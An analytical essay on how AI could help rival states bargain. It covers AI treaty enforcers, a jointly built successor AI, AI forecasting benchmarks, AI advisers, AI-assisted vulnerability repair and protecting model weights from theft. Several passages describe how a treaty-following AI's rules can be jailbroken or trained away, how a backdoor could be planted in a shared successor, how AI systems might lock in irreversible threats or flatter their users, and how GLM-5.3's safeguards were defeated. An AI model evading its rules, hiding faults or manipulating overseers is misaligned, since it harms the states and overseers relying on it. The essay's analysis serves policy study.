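In *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), Maas and Olasunkanmi propose agents that follow their principals' instructions unless doing so would breach a treaty. A government whose army and laboratories depended on such agents would find it harder to cheat. But Patell and Guest list several ways around a similar safeguard. Users still get models to break their rules, and anyone with a model's parameters can cheaply train its refusals away. A state could use an undisclosed model, or a weapon that AI had helped to invent but that no longer required the AI. An agent would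 also have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same rule. Such a permanent rule could prevent people from correcting mistakes in the system.

### A successor that both sides build

Even if each side could read the other's AI perfectly, the two systems would still work for different principals. The two sides could instead build a successor AI together and give it control of the resources they might otherwise fight over. Its instructions would fix the split, perhaps at 55 to 45, and neither side could run or alter it alone. If the rising side had handed over the chips and weapons behind its growth, that growth would strengthen the joint system instead of helping the rising side demand 80 percent.

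AI systems might find such a merger much easier than people do. Large companies lose a lot of effort to supervision, office politics and red tape, because employees keep their own aims whatever their contracts say. Copies of an AI that shared one aim would need far less supervision. Two systems with different aims could agree on a weighted mixture of those aims and design a successor to pursue it, and each could inspect the successor's design and training. Human leaders can't combine their minds or check each other's in this way.

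The parties would still have to agree on the weights, and easy enforcement doesn't settle whether the declining side should get 51 or 69. But enforcement may often be the bigger obstacle. Powell argues that this is true even when the prize can't be divided. The two sides could avoid the damage of a war by drawing lots with the same odds, but the loser may fight anyway. If a side with a 60% chance of winning a war lost the draw and then attacked, its overall chance of getting the prize would be 60% + 40% × 60% = 84%. Its rival would keep the prize only 16% of the time, compared with 40% in an immediate war, and so would refuse the draw. A successor that already controlled the prize could make the result final.

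Building the successor would be risky. One side might secretly train it to favour them, and the side with better methods would have to reveal some of them. Both sides would also need to give up the weapons and AI systems that would let them overpower the successor later. Joint custody, such as encrypting the model under two keys, would prevent either side from changing it after training but would not remove a fault planted earlier.

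A less ambitious option is to share the sources of power without merging the systems. Fearon notes that a rising state may have an incentive to give away some of its new strength, because this can prevent an attack. European powers sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains for this reason. In the example, a transfer of chips or models that kept the declining side's chance at 45% would make peace possible without a shared successor.

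### An AI with the power to enforce a treaty

Within a country, people sign contracts because they expect the state to punish anyone who breaks them. Powell compares the problem between states to arbitration, which can spare both parties an expensive lawsuit but is of little use if the loser can ignore the ruling. States have sometimes created an authority above themselves. The American states gave military power to a federal government, and members of the European Union have given up some sovereignty. But rival great powers have never trusted a global institution with enough force to control them.

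An AI enforcer would apply terms the parties had agreed on in advance. It might control access to a large store of chips, for example, and cut off a party that carried out a forbidden training run. Patell and Guest discuss a harsher device that would automatically lock or destroy important American assets if it detected an American first strike. The penalty, like the collateral, would have to exceed the 35 the rising side could gain by breaking the 55–45 split, so the enforcer's power would have to keep pace with the growth of the states it controls.

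Some hope that AI could give stronger guarantees than any human institution. Officials retire, take bribes or favour their own country, while an AI could in principle follow the same rules indefinitely. On the most optimistic view, this could end rivalry between great powers. States could spend less on their armies and share the savings, since none would have to fear that another would exploit its weakness.

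This view depends on AI systems being able to construct a deal that will hold, and on people trusting them enough to accept it. People would not need to understand every detail, just as few people understand all the systems they rely on now. Leaders might come to trust AI systems as they used them to run more of the economy and the armed forces, and the AI systems could explain why a deal was better than the alternative.

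The conditions could fail in several ways. A country might irreversibly forbid its AI to bargain. The systems might be unable to verify each other. One side might value its rival's losses for their own sake, so the destruction of a war would no longer give both sides a reason to settle. If the systems were loyal to leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders could use the enforcer to divide power among themselves.

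### Handing over power before the enforcer has proved itself

Nobody can yet tell from inspecting an AI's parameters how it will behave in untested situations. This is a serious problem for an AI enforcer, whose most important decision might come only once, during a crisis between great powers.

The best reply is that the declining side doesn't have to trust the enforcer completely. Suppose fighting now is worth 50 to the declining side. The rising side offers it 55, but it would get only 20 if the enforcer failed and the rising side exploited its new strength. The declining side should accept if it thinks the enforcer is more than 86% likely to work. If the offer is 65, it needs to be only 67% sure. The rising side would still get 35, which is more than the 30 it expects from fighting this year. Better terms can compensate for some doubt about the enforcer, but only within the range that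 both sides prefer to war.

Patell and Guest make a similar point about uncertainty. A rival that isn't sure whether the United States will gain a decisive advantage, or would abuse it, needs less reassurance than one that is certain of both. If the declining side thinks there is only an even chance that power will shift, the most the rising side would concede next year is 70 without a shift and 40 with one, for an average of 55. That is more than the declining side can get by attacking now. Reassurance also may not have to last forever if the weaker side expects to catch up.

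The parties might also have to disarm before they know that the enforcer works. They could start by handing over something less important, such as a small store of chips, and hand over more as the enforcer's record improves. A model by Fearon, which Powell discusses, gives some support for this. In it, states bargain over territory that is itself a source of power. If each small concession changes the military balance only slightly, the states never fight. War becomes possible when one concession causes a large jump. In Powell's version, if fighting would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points to make war certain.

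So the parties would do better to hand over chips or weapons in many small steps. But some steps are hard to make small. A state that gives up its last secure nuclear weapons, for example, loses its deterrent at once. A long record of minor cases is also weak evidence of how an enforcer would behave in a major one, and rapid AI progress could shift the balance of power before the parties had finished. If small agreements did succeed, they might lead quickly to larger ones, and a binding settlement could then permanently lock in terms that favoured whoever was strongest when the parties signed it.

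### Threats and the race to commit first

A device that makes promises believable also makes threats believable, as the dispute over the 100 shows. This year, both sides would rather accept any split that gives the declining side between 50 and 70 than fight. Suppose the rising side gives an AI control of its army, with irreversible orders to attack unless the rising side receives 49. The declining side then gets 51 if it gives in and 50 if it fights, so it gives in. The rising side has taken almost the whole gain from peace by committing first.

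The declining side could do the same and lock in a demand for 69. If both act before learning of the other's commitment, their demands add up to 118 and they fight, although each would have settled for much less. The advantage of moving first also gives both sides a reason to deploy such systems before testing them properly.

Readable agents offer a partial defence, because they can make their commitments depend on the other side's. Each side could announce that it will accept an equal division of the gain, which here means 60 for the declining side and 40 for the rising side, and that it will refuse greedier demands often enough to make them unprofitable. If the declining side refuses a demand for 49 half the time, the rising side gets either 49 or 30, an average of 39.5, which is slightly less than the 40 it would have got by being fair. This deters greed at a lower risk of war than always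 refusing. But if the two sides disagree about what is fair, each may refuse demands that the other considers reasonable.

An obedient AI could still end up in such a conflict. Its developers might commit it to a bargaining strategy early, under pressure from a rival, and discover too late that the strategy can't handle incompatible demands. Its advice could gradually and unintentionally change what its overseers want. A crisis might cut the overseers off, leaving the AI to act on a mistaken idea of their wishes. In each case the AI could be trying to do what people want and still start a war that they would have rejected after careful thought.

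Research on bargaining could reduce these dangers if it produced better strategies before anyone made irreversible commitments. Developers could also require human approval for any threat to use force, and rivals could agree to ban systems that make threats nobody can withdraw. A ban would need its own verification. Human approval would make threats less credible, so a government that relied on them might refuse to require it.

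## Forecasts that rivals could share

Even with a reliable enforcer, rivals may fail to agree on terms because each expects to win a fight. In the dispute over a prize worth 100, suppose the first side still gives itself a 60% chance of winning, but the second side's analysts put that chance at 30%. The first side insists on at least 50. The second now values a fight at 70 − 10 = 60, so it will concede at most 40. No split satisfies both, although neither is bluffing and both would keep any deal they signed.

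### How much disagreement a deal can survive

Let *p*₁ be the first side's estimate of its own chance of winning and *p*₂ the second side's estimate of that same chance. If the prize is worth *V* and the costs are again *c*A and *c*B, the first demands at least *p*₁*V* − *c*A and the second concedes at most *p*₂*V* + *c*B. A deal is possible only if

*p*₁ − *p*₂ ≤ (*c*A + *c*B) / *V*

In the example, the estimates can differ by up to 20 percentage points. In the table, the first side's estimate stays at 60%, so that side always insists on at least 50.

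| Second side's estimate of the first side's chance | Most the second side will concede | Splits both would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 50 to 70 |
| 45% | 55 | 50 to 55 |
| 40% | 50 | exactly 50 |
| 30% | 40 | none |

The largest gap between the rivals' forecasts that still allows a deal shrinks as the stakes grow. If advanced AI raised the prize to 400 and a fight still cost 20, a gap of more than 5 percentage points would rule out a deal. A gap prevents a deal only when it comes from optimism. If each side underrates its own chances, the range of deals both would accept widens.

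A shared estimate can prevent a war even if it is wrong. If both sides believed that the first had an 80% chance of winning when the true chance was 60%, they would still avoid a war, because both would accept any split that gave the first side between 70 and 90. But the second side would give up about 20 more than it needed to. Accuracy matters mainly because no government would knowingly risk such a loss by relying on a forecaster it didn't trust.

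### Keeping score

A good record is the obvious reason to trust a forecaster, and researchers began tracking forecasters' accuracy because experts disagreed so much. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts held contradictory views of how the Cold War was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Tetlock collected their predictions, waited, and found that the specialists had done barely better than chance. He later identified a small group of people, the superforecasters, with unusually accurate records.

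The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to an event that happens and a 30% chance to one that doesn't:

(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
(0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

The average is 0.065. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

The best-known test of AI forecasters is ForecastBench, which Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced with a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about the future. Nobody knows the answers when the models reply, so a model can't have read them during training. The first comparison put 200 of the questions to language models, members of the public and expert forecasters. Half of the questions now come from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts, and the other half from prediction markets and forecasting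 platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, adjusts scores for question difficulty because different forecasters answer different questions.

AI forecasting improved steadily. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report that a model from October 2024 scored 0.117 and one from a year later scored 0.102 (lower scores are better). Superforecasters were still ahead by 0.017. In January 2026, Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend and expected AI to catch up in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

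By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had already reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, divides each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model produce the final number. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, it would do so 14–16% of the time. Failing to find a difference does not establish that these systems are as accurate as superforecasters.

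Harford reports that by October the best specialised systems scored 68.8 on the benchmark's 100-point index, compared with 68.9 for a typical superforecaster and 62.8 for an ordinary person. Epoch AI explains that an uninformed guess scores 50, so both the best systems and the superforecasters are a long way from perfect foresight.

### The dispute over parity

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from July 2024, when superforecasters answered once and worked largely alone. They normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and research has found that teams do better than individuals. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time. It promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 and was still collecting the new human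 forecasts in October.

The number of entrants is another problem. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster's warning that, with enough attempts, some AI system will pass the human mark by chance. The warning came from a survey published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028.

The most detailed analysis, a pseudonymous study called *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), covers the questions that come from markets. Forecasters see the market price when they answer these questions, so they could do fairly well by repeating it. The study compared 527 entries with the price they had been shown. After correcting for the number of tests, it found that 442 were clearly worse than the price and none was clearly better.

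Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Cassi's average error was 0.022 Brier points lower than the market's (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040), and the superforecasters' was 0.017 lower (0.002 to 0.035). Either result would count as an edge over the market on its own, but about 90 entries had no clear disadvantage, and if none of them had any skill beyond the price, about two would look this good by chance. Dominus adds that other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis, which makes luck a less convincing explanation.

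Ordinary models did much better when given the market price. The institute's baseline models scored 51.5 without it, barely better than guessing, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by copying the price. This is a concern for diplomacy, because no market sets a price on who would win a secret military contest. Specialised systems that can search for evidence should do better than the baseline models in that situation, but the benchmark doesn't show how much better.

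Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions, in which AI matched the market but didn't beat it. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters were certain of a cut, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s in percentage terms and the AI's briefly fell below 90%. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but a single correct forecast doesn't show that the superforecasters' certainty was justified.

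The forecasting platform Metaculus has run a better test of people against machines. Its professional forecasters (Pros) answer fresh questions and can discuss them, and the AI systems (bots) can't see the Pros' answers. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analysed the spring round, in which ten Pros answered 99 questions that the bots also faced. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) covers the next round. A score of zero would mean a tie.

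| Season | Score of the bot team against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the true outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did. A score of −0.26 means a shortfall of about a quarter of one percent, which is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot in the summer.

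This is stronger evidence of parity than ForecastBench, because it deals with both the old human baseline and the lack of discussion. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) describes how he changed his mind after writing a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with an AI forecasting company, Preseen, whose system read election results in Amharic to answer one question. He estimates that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour.

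### People who forecast with AI

Governments are unlikely to simply accept an AI's forecast, so it matters how well people forecast with AI's help. Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people forecasting questions. Those with a GPT-4-Turbo assistant were 24–28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker model. As *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes, accuracy improved even when the assistant had been told to be overconfident, though the researchers couldn't establish why.

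A smaller, newer experiment had more mixed results. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) compared 77 people who forecast 30 live questions from the prediction market Polymarket, some with AI and some without.

| Forecasters | Number of people | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
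| People who used the model to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| Four models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The people who wanted the AI to confirm a guess did worse than those without AI, and worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Two of the groups had only nine members, and people adopted these styles on their own, so the styles may not have caused the differences. Those who reasoned with the model were also more curious and more willing to admit that they might be wrong. Still, the result is worrying for diplomacy, since an official who consults an AI after choosing a policy is in much the same position as the people who wanted a guess confirmed.

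### Why accurate forecasters may still disagree

In March 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg and colleagues. They had brought together 22 superforecasters and subject experts, some worried about AI and some sceptical, to try to settle their disagreement. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups argued for weeks, but neither moved much towards the other.

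The participants also looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that might change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 1 point of the 20-point gap. The two groups were closer about the next thousand years, over which the sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI at 30% and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon the danger would come, which two governments would also have to agree on before slowing down.

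A gap like this could decide whether a state races. In the race game from the opening section, a lone racer earns 5 and mutual restraint earns 3. Suppose racing alone risks a catastrophe with a payoff of −20. A leader who puts the risk at 20% expects 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0 from racing and would rather hold back, while a leader who puts it at 0.12% expects about 4.97 and would race.

Past accuracy can't easily show which leader is right, because the event is so rare. If one forecaster gives such events a 1% chance and another gives them 5%, the first expects one event in 100 independent cases and the second expects five. It would take roughly 100 cases to separate them with any confidence, and nobody will observe that many comparable cases for great-power wars or AI catastrophes. Scores on short-term questions help only if the same skill carries over to long-term ones, and *Hurdles of using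 forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) calls even excellent forecasters an imperfect fit for long-term questions. A question about 2100 will also stay open for decades after the rivals have had to decide.

AI progress may be unusually hard to forecast. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, within the year, and it has since solved one. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was close for most of the tests it covered. Forecasters expected a score of 40% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems and the result was 40.7%, but they were 20 points too low on a test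 called Cybench. Rivals who shared a forecast that was too low could agree with each other and still start restraining themselves too late.

Negotiators also need conditional forecasts, such as the chance of war if they sign a treaty and the chance if they don't. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI was significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected AI to improve gradually but thought it was still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters.

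Even a good conditional forecast may mislead a negotiator. States that sign treaties may already be on better terms, so a lower chance of war after a signature doesn't show that the treaty would make war less likely. Alexander describes an attempt to measure skill at predicting a decision's effects with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows. Governments can't replay a real negotiation, and nobody yet knows how well results from the game would apply to one.

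### Forecasts that change what they predict

If both rivals believe the same forecaster, its announcement can decide what they do. In the trust dilemma from the opening section, each developer should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so. If a trusted forecaster announced a 99% chance that both would hold back, both would, and if it announced 1%, both would race. Either forecast would earn an excellent Brier score, so the rivals can't tell from the forecaster's record of accuracy whether it chose the better outcome. Harford cites the philosopher Carissa Véliz's warning that the surest way to know where someone will be is to put them there, and he is not wholly reassured by the prospect of powerful companies controlling such systems.

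A forecast can similarly harm a proposed agreement. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked two companies' systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty that slowed AI and used cryptography to verify it. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. Officials who believed these estimates might stop working on the treaty and so help make them accurate. A forecast of what would happen if both governments made a serious effort would be more useful, but AI is worse at conditional forecasts.

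Alexander supports such a treaty, and he set aside the forecasting systems' answers because he thought the question was unlike those they were good at. He may well be right, but he admits that he rejected the forecasts the first time they conflicted with his views. Leaders with more at stake will find similar reasons to do so. Alexander also points out that governments already pursue policies that almost no expert supports, and he doubts that adding an AI expert would change this.

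A probability on its own may also be hard to use. de Neufville argues that decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would change it, and he expects AI to be good at answering those questions. Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* describes a service that would answer questions about the future as easily as a search engine. A reader experienced in scenario planning replied that planners often gain more from meeting and thinking together than from the document they produce.

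Some evidence supports that reply. According to Harford, Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. Officials from rival states could forecast the same short-term questions in a joint tournament, with AI supplying the research. They would learn how far to trust each other's judgement and their own. But Rosenberg's group also talked at length and hardly converged, so a tournament would probably help more with disputes that events will soon settle than with disputes about the next century.

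### Advisers with shared standards of evidence

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber has the more ambitious hope that AI advisers could help humanity avoid a dangerous intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems and progress accelerates out of control. He argues that if people trust AI advisers, the advisers deserve this trust because they use reliable methods to find the truth, and different advisers share enough of these methods to trust one another's reasoning, then they would all advise against an intelligence explosion if and only if it was dangerous. Humanity could then, in his view, coordinate around their advice.

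He describes two ways this might happen. In one, almost everyone has such an adviser, learns of the danger and knows that everyone else has received similar advice. The resulting supermajority halts the race. In the other, the advisers serve governments, explain which moves would provoke an attack and suggest ways to verify restraint. Because every government knows that its rivals are hearing the same thing, each has less to fear from a miscalculation.

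The idea resembles a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann, which Goldhaber mentions in a footnote. Under the theorem, two perfectly rational people who start from the same beliefs and know each other's current estimates can't keep disagreeing. Real advisers won't be perfectly rational, so Goldhaber treats shared methods as a separate requirement.

Similar errors would help rivals agree. Suppose each side's forecast of who would win is typically off by 15 points, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The two forecasts would then differ by more than the permitted 20 points, in the direction that prevents a deal, about 17% of the time. If the errors had a correlation of 0.75, this would happen only about 3% of the time.

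*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested whether models make the same errors by putting 568 settled questions to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1–0.3 among people. But the measure is flawed because it subtracts the same outcome from each model's forecast on a question, so the errors correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. If half of the events happened and two models picked random numbers between 0 and 1, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.75.

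Spiro also found that all three models tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen, by 7 to 14 points on average, and that all were less accurate than the human crowd. These models are old, but consulting several models would not remove a bias they all share. Two governments that relied on the same biased models might avoid a war and still both misjudge the danger from AI.

Shared methods also don't give advisers the same evidence. An American adviser would see American secrets and a Chinese adviser Chinese ones, so both could reason perfectly and still reach different estimates. Each government could tell the other its adviser's estimate, but a government that gains from seeming strong has a reason to misreport it. The rivals would need something like the AI auditor to confirm the secrets behind each estimate, or a sealed machine that read both sides' files and produced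 a single estimate.

Even complete agreement about the facts might not stop a race. Goldhaber's argument is strongest when the danger is a catastrophe that would hit everyone, because the advice then lowers the expected value of winning as well as describing the rival. But suppose winning is worth 5, mutual restraint is worth 3, and both advisers put the risk of catastrophe from racing alone at 5%. A leader who values the catastrophe at −50 expects 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 50 = 2.25 from racing alone and prefers mutual restraint. A leader who values it at −20 expects 3.75 and races. If the winner would gain power at the loser's expense without much risk to itself, a faithful adviser might recommend racing.

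Goldhaber raises several objections himself. Advisers might flatter their users, AI companies might quietly discourage concern about catastrophic risks, and many groups would falsely advertise their systems as truthful. Reliable advisers might also take longer to build than more powerful AI. He thinks shared institutions for testing and auditing advisers could determine whether these problems are overcome.

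Two governments could try a simple version of such a test now. They could give their AI advisers the same file on a past crisis that neither system had seen and compare the estimates. Each government could then give its own adviser its secret documents from the time. If the estimates were close at first and moved apart after the secret documents were added, the governments would know that better reasoning alone wouldn't make the estimates agree.

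## Defences that make cheating and attack less rewarding

Two leaders who accept the same forecast may still race if the gains from winning are large enough. Better defences could reduce those gains. If a state's computer networks, laboratories and hospitals can withstand most of what a rival with stronger AI could do to them, the rival gains less by pulling ahead and the state loses less by holding back. A state can also start building such defences without waiting for an agreement with its rival.

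### How defences change the race

In the race game from the opening section, a developer that races alone earns 5 and the one that holds back earns 0. Suppose good defences cut the racing developer's payoff to 2.5 and raise the other's to 2.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 2, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, 2 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 2.5 by racing. If B races, A gets 2 by holding back and 1 by racing. Each side now does better by holding back, whatever the other does. Either change alone would achieve less.

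| Payoff for holding back alone | Payoff for racing alone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Both race |
| 0 | 2.5 | Each holds back only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to |
| 2 | 5 | Each wants to race while the other holds back |
| 2 | 2.5 | Both hold back |

Defences may also make a mutual race less harmful, which reduces the incentive to hold back. If they raised the payoff of a mutual race from 1 to 2.2, racing would again be the best reply to a rival that races. Both sides could still settle on restraint, and each would need only a 29% chance that the other would hold back to make doing the same worthwhile. But ruling out a mutual race would take a further change, such as a penalty for racing.

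The new numbers fit states better than companies. Much of a company's gain from releasing first comes from customers, and secure software doesn't reduce that part. A state that hopes to use its lead against a rival's networks or armed forces could lose much more of its gain. Nobody has measured these payoffs, so we can only guess whether real defences would lower the payoff of 5 to below 3.

Defences can also restore a bargaining range that a first-strike advantage has eliminated. In the earlier example, the first side had a 75% chance of winning if it attacked and a 45% chance if the other side did, so no division was acceptable to both. If defences changed those chances to 65% and 55%, the first side would accept as little as 55 and the second would concede up to 65. A deal is possible whenever the advantage of striking first is smaller than the combined costs of the fight, which are 20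 here.

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, developed a related idea, "d/acc", in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" for defensive, decentralised or democratic. He wanted developers to concentrate on technology that lets people protect themselves without putting a central authority in charge.

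### Finding and repairing software flaws

Almost all large institutions depend on software with flaws that nobody has noticed yet. An AI model can read the code, report a suspected flaw and help confirm that it is real. The people who maintain the software then write a patch, and users install it.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began a large trial of this approach. It gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from the public because nobody had safeguards strong enough to prevent its misuse. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software in about a month, and that several were finding flaws over ten times faster than before.

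Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. The numbers fell steeply between discovery and repair.

| Stage reached by late May 2026 | Serious flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| The model suspected a serious flaw | 6,202 |
| Human experts had assessed the report | 1,752 |
| The experts agreed that the flaw was real and serious | 1,094 |
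| Anthropic had told the maintainers, in some cases before any expert check | 530 |
| The maintainers had patched the flaw | 75 |

Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch. Many maintainers are volunteers who were already handling large numbers of poor AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public and most of that time remained.

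Few fixes had appeared in Anthropic's public record by November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 reported flaws of all severities and only 217 marked as fixed. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added about 215 findings a day and recorded about two fixes a week. The security company VulnCheck calls the result a staggering failure.

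The record surely misses many repairs. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number marked as fixed. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. Companies that used a less powerful public model on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. So repair can be quick when the organisation that finds a flaw also controls the code and pays people to fix it.

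The quality of the findings is also disputed. Anthropic reported that about 91% of the serious findings its experts had assessed were real flaws. But VulnCheck notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier complains that Anthropic won't release the details outsiders need to judge its claims. VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws, and infers that the danger was exaggerated. But attackers may have used so few because defenders repaired the flaws in time.

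AI can propose patches too, but someone must still check that a patch works and doesn't break anything else, and maintainers have less and less time to do this. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that an open-weight model could already exploit the "patch gap", the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. A fix that takes weeks to reach users may therefore leave them less safe for a while.

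Installing patches in a hurry is also risky, and a run of outages in November 2026 drew attention to the dangers. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide halt in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency had problems the following week. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the government and the companies saw no evidence of an attack or of any link between the failures.

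Officials tied only the NSA outage to security repairs. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had failed to restart after urgent patching, which followed the discovery of flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. AI had helped find those flaws. Microsoft traced its outage to a defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and ruled out AI as the cause. The episode is therefore weak evidence that AI-assisted repair is causing widespread failures. But it shows how much damage one faulty update can do, so operators have good reason to test patches before installing them.

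### How long defenders have to prepare

Defenders benefit most if they can use a powerful model before attackers have one as good. Many attackers have to rely on open-weight models, since the developers of closed models can monitor users and cut them off. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, Barry found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview and 171 for the best closed models. They caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

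A gap of six and a half months is about 200 days. If defenders find a flaw after 30 days and its maintainers take the full 90 days to write a patch, users have 80 days left to install it. If defenders find the flaw after 120 days, the patch may arrive too late. Each stronger model opens another such gap, because it can find flaws earlier models missed.

The time open-weight models take to catch up with frontier models on cyber tasks may be getting shorter. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap at six to ten months for open-weight models released during most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in summer 2026, put it at four to seven months. The simulated networks in these tests had no active defenders, so an open-weight model that matches a frontier model's score might not do equally well against a guarded network.

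Defenders also lose part of their head start if they can't use the best models immediately. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, concluded that models of similar ability had arrived and that simple methods defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its researchers also acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. In early September, just after GLM-5.3's release, Anthropic's public record listed 202 open-source fixes.

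The gap protects mainly against criminals and weaker states. It offers less protection against a rival great power, because a state with its own advanced AI industry doesn't have to wait for an open-weight release, and its best models may be better than any its companies publish.

### Keeping model weights from thieves

A thief who copied a model's weights (its trained parameters) would get the result of an expensive training run almost for free. Forethought suggests that strong information security would limit the spread of powerful models, which could make it easier to agree not to race.

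Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead and wants to pause for three months of safety tests. If its weights stay secret and the rival keeps working, the leader is still three months ahead when the tests end. If the rival steals the weights as the pause begins and can build on them at the normal pace, the leader finishes three months behind. With a lead of *L* months and a pause of *P* months, the leader stays ahead on average only if the chance of theft is below

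1 − *P*/*L*

which is 50% here. For a five-month pause, the limit falls to about 17%. Better security therefore lets a leader afford a longer pause, even if the rival has agreed to nothing.

Limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold a model's weights makes the weights harder to steal. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying it out would take a little over three minutes at ten gigabytes a second, but 23 days at one megabyte a second, which would give security staff time to notice. The slower connection can still carry users' questions and the model's answers, because text takes up very little space. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025.

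Developers can also store the weights in fewer places, give fewer employees access to them and run the model in sealed processors, though researchers have broken current versions of these processors. In a race between great powers, the thieves that matter most are the most capable states. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, concluded that protection against them would need much more investment over several years.

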